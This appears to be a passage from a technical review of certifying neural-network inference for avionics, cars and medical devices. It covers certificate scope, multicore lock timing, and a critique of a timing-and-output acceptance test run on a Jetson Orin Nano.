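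*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (Faure-Gignoux, 2026) reports that the aviation company Daedalean selected a design inspired by the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open-source accelerator for FPGAs. An open design lets an assessor inspect the hardware, but the software tools need evidence too. The accelerator's original compiler did not suit DO-178C certification, so researchers wrote a separate one.

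Neural networks are being introduced first in less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is level D. The multicore guidance does not apply if everything on a chip is level D or E, so this precedent offers little help with interference. EASA will not at first accept machine learning in level A or B items, so level C is the highest level initially open to a network in Europe.

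On the software side, companies can reuse certified components. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, describes a run-time library from his employer AdaCore that schedules tasks on several cores. It derives from an already certified single-core version, and only 15 conditional statements separate the two, so developers can reuse much of the earlier evidence. The library fixes each task and each interrupt to one core. It also grants locks in order of request, so the longest wait for a lock is

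B = (n − 1) · C

where n is the number of cores and C the longest time any task holds the lock. With four cores and 20 µs, that is 60 µs. This bounds waiting for locks, but C itself can grow if other cores slow down memory access, and the library can't prevent that.

Certificates for car platforms have similar limits. Suppliers usually develop a chip or operating system as a "safety element out of context", which means they assume how a carmaker will use it. They list these assumptions in a safety manual, and the certificate holds only if the carmaker's use matches them. For example, TÜV Rheinland has certified BlackBerry's QNX OS for Safety for uses up to ASIL D, but that certificate doesn't establish a WCET for a network running on the operating system.

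| Approval or certificate | What it covers | Timing work left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of multicore avionics equipment | That equipment, with its approved hardware, software and settings | Nearly everything for another product that uses the same processor |
| Certified run-time library or operating system | The listed version, used as its manual requires | WCETs, interference and schedulability of the programs on it |
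| Chip certificate | The chip's development and its handling of hardware faults | Execution times, and interference between the customer's programs |
| Certificate for a supplier's development process | The supplier's procedures | All timing evidence for the product |
| FAA agreement on the altitude network | How to show compliance for that function at level D | Evidence for any more critical function |

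When a vendor describes a platform as "ASIL D certified", an assessor should ask for the certificate's scope and the safety manual. The GPU driver matters most for inference, because it may fall outside the certificate even if the operating system is covered.

### An acceptance condition for medical devices

Medical-device makers face a similar problem, because a test of accuracy alone can pass a device that is too slow. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* proposes a combined test. The device passes if, under load,

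- no output probability moves by more than 0.05 from its value without load, and
- the 99th percentile of inference time is at most 100 ms, for a device that runs ten times a second.

The experiment ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano, with 5,000 inferences at each load level. In the hardest test, other programs loaded the CPU to 75%, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and used four Bluetooth connections. Under this load, inference averaged 104.0 ms on the CPU, with a 99th percentile of 165.1 ms, and 10.6 ms on the GPU. If an image arrived every 100 ms and the device queued them all, CPU inference would fall an average of 4 ms further behind with each image, or 2.4 s in a minute. No output changed by more than 0.025 in 107,500 inferences.

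Inference on the CPU failed the timing condition at a much lower load than the combined load the paper emphasizes. With the CPU only 25% loaded, the average time was 33.4 ms, a third of the limit, but the 99th percentile was 111.4 ms, above the limit.

The GPU results are less convincing. The paper reports that running up to four other programs on the GPU had no effect on inference time. This is surprising because programs on a Jetson's GPU normally take equal turns. The paper gives only an overall GPU figure of 10.6 ms, with no separate results for those runs. Another test filled up to 90% of the memory, but filling memory does not necessarily create heavy traffic, so this did not replace a test with heavy memory traffic. The GPU and CPU versions also used different software and number formats, and the paper states that hardware isolation alone can't explain the difference in speed.

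Checking timing and output together under load is a clear improvement on testing accuracy alone, but the 99th percentile is the wrong limit for a safety function. It allows one result in a hundred to be late, which at ten results a second means 360 an hour, and it doesn't limit how late they are. A device could even produce 49 late results in a row during a 5,000-inference test, giving no timely output for almost five seconds, and still pass. The output condition compares the network only with itself, so a network that is consistently wrong would meet it.

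A stronger condition would use the device's hazard analysis to limit the number of late results in any short period, and would apply to the whole chain from sensor to output. The test would also need to be longer, because even if all 5,000 inferences were on time and independent, the true rate could still be about 22 late results an hour.

The paper also presents its condition as a way to meet an FDA draft guidance from January 2025. It states that the guidance "requires" robustness testing, but FDA guidance is not binding. It cites clause 6.3.2 of IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, as requiring timing tests, but that clause concerns the re-release of modified software. A manufacturer should check both documents before using the condition in a submission.
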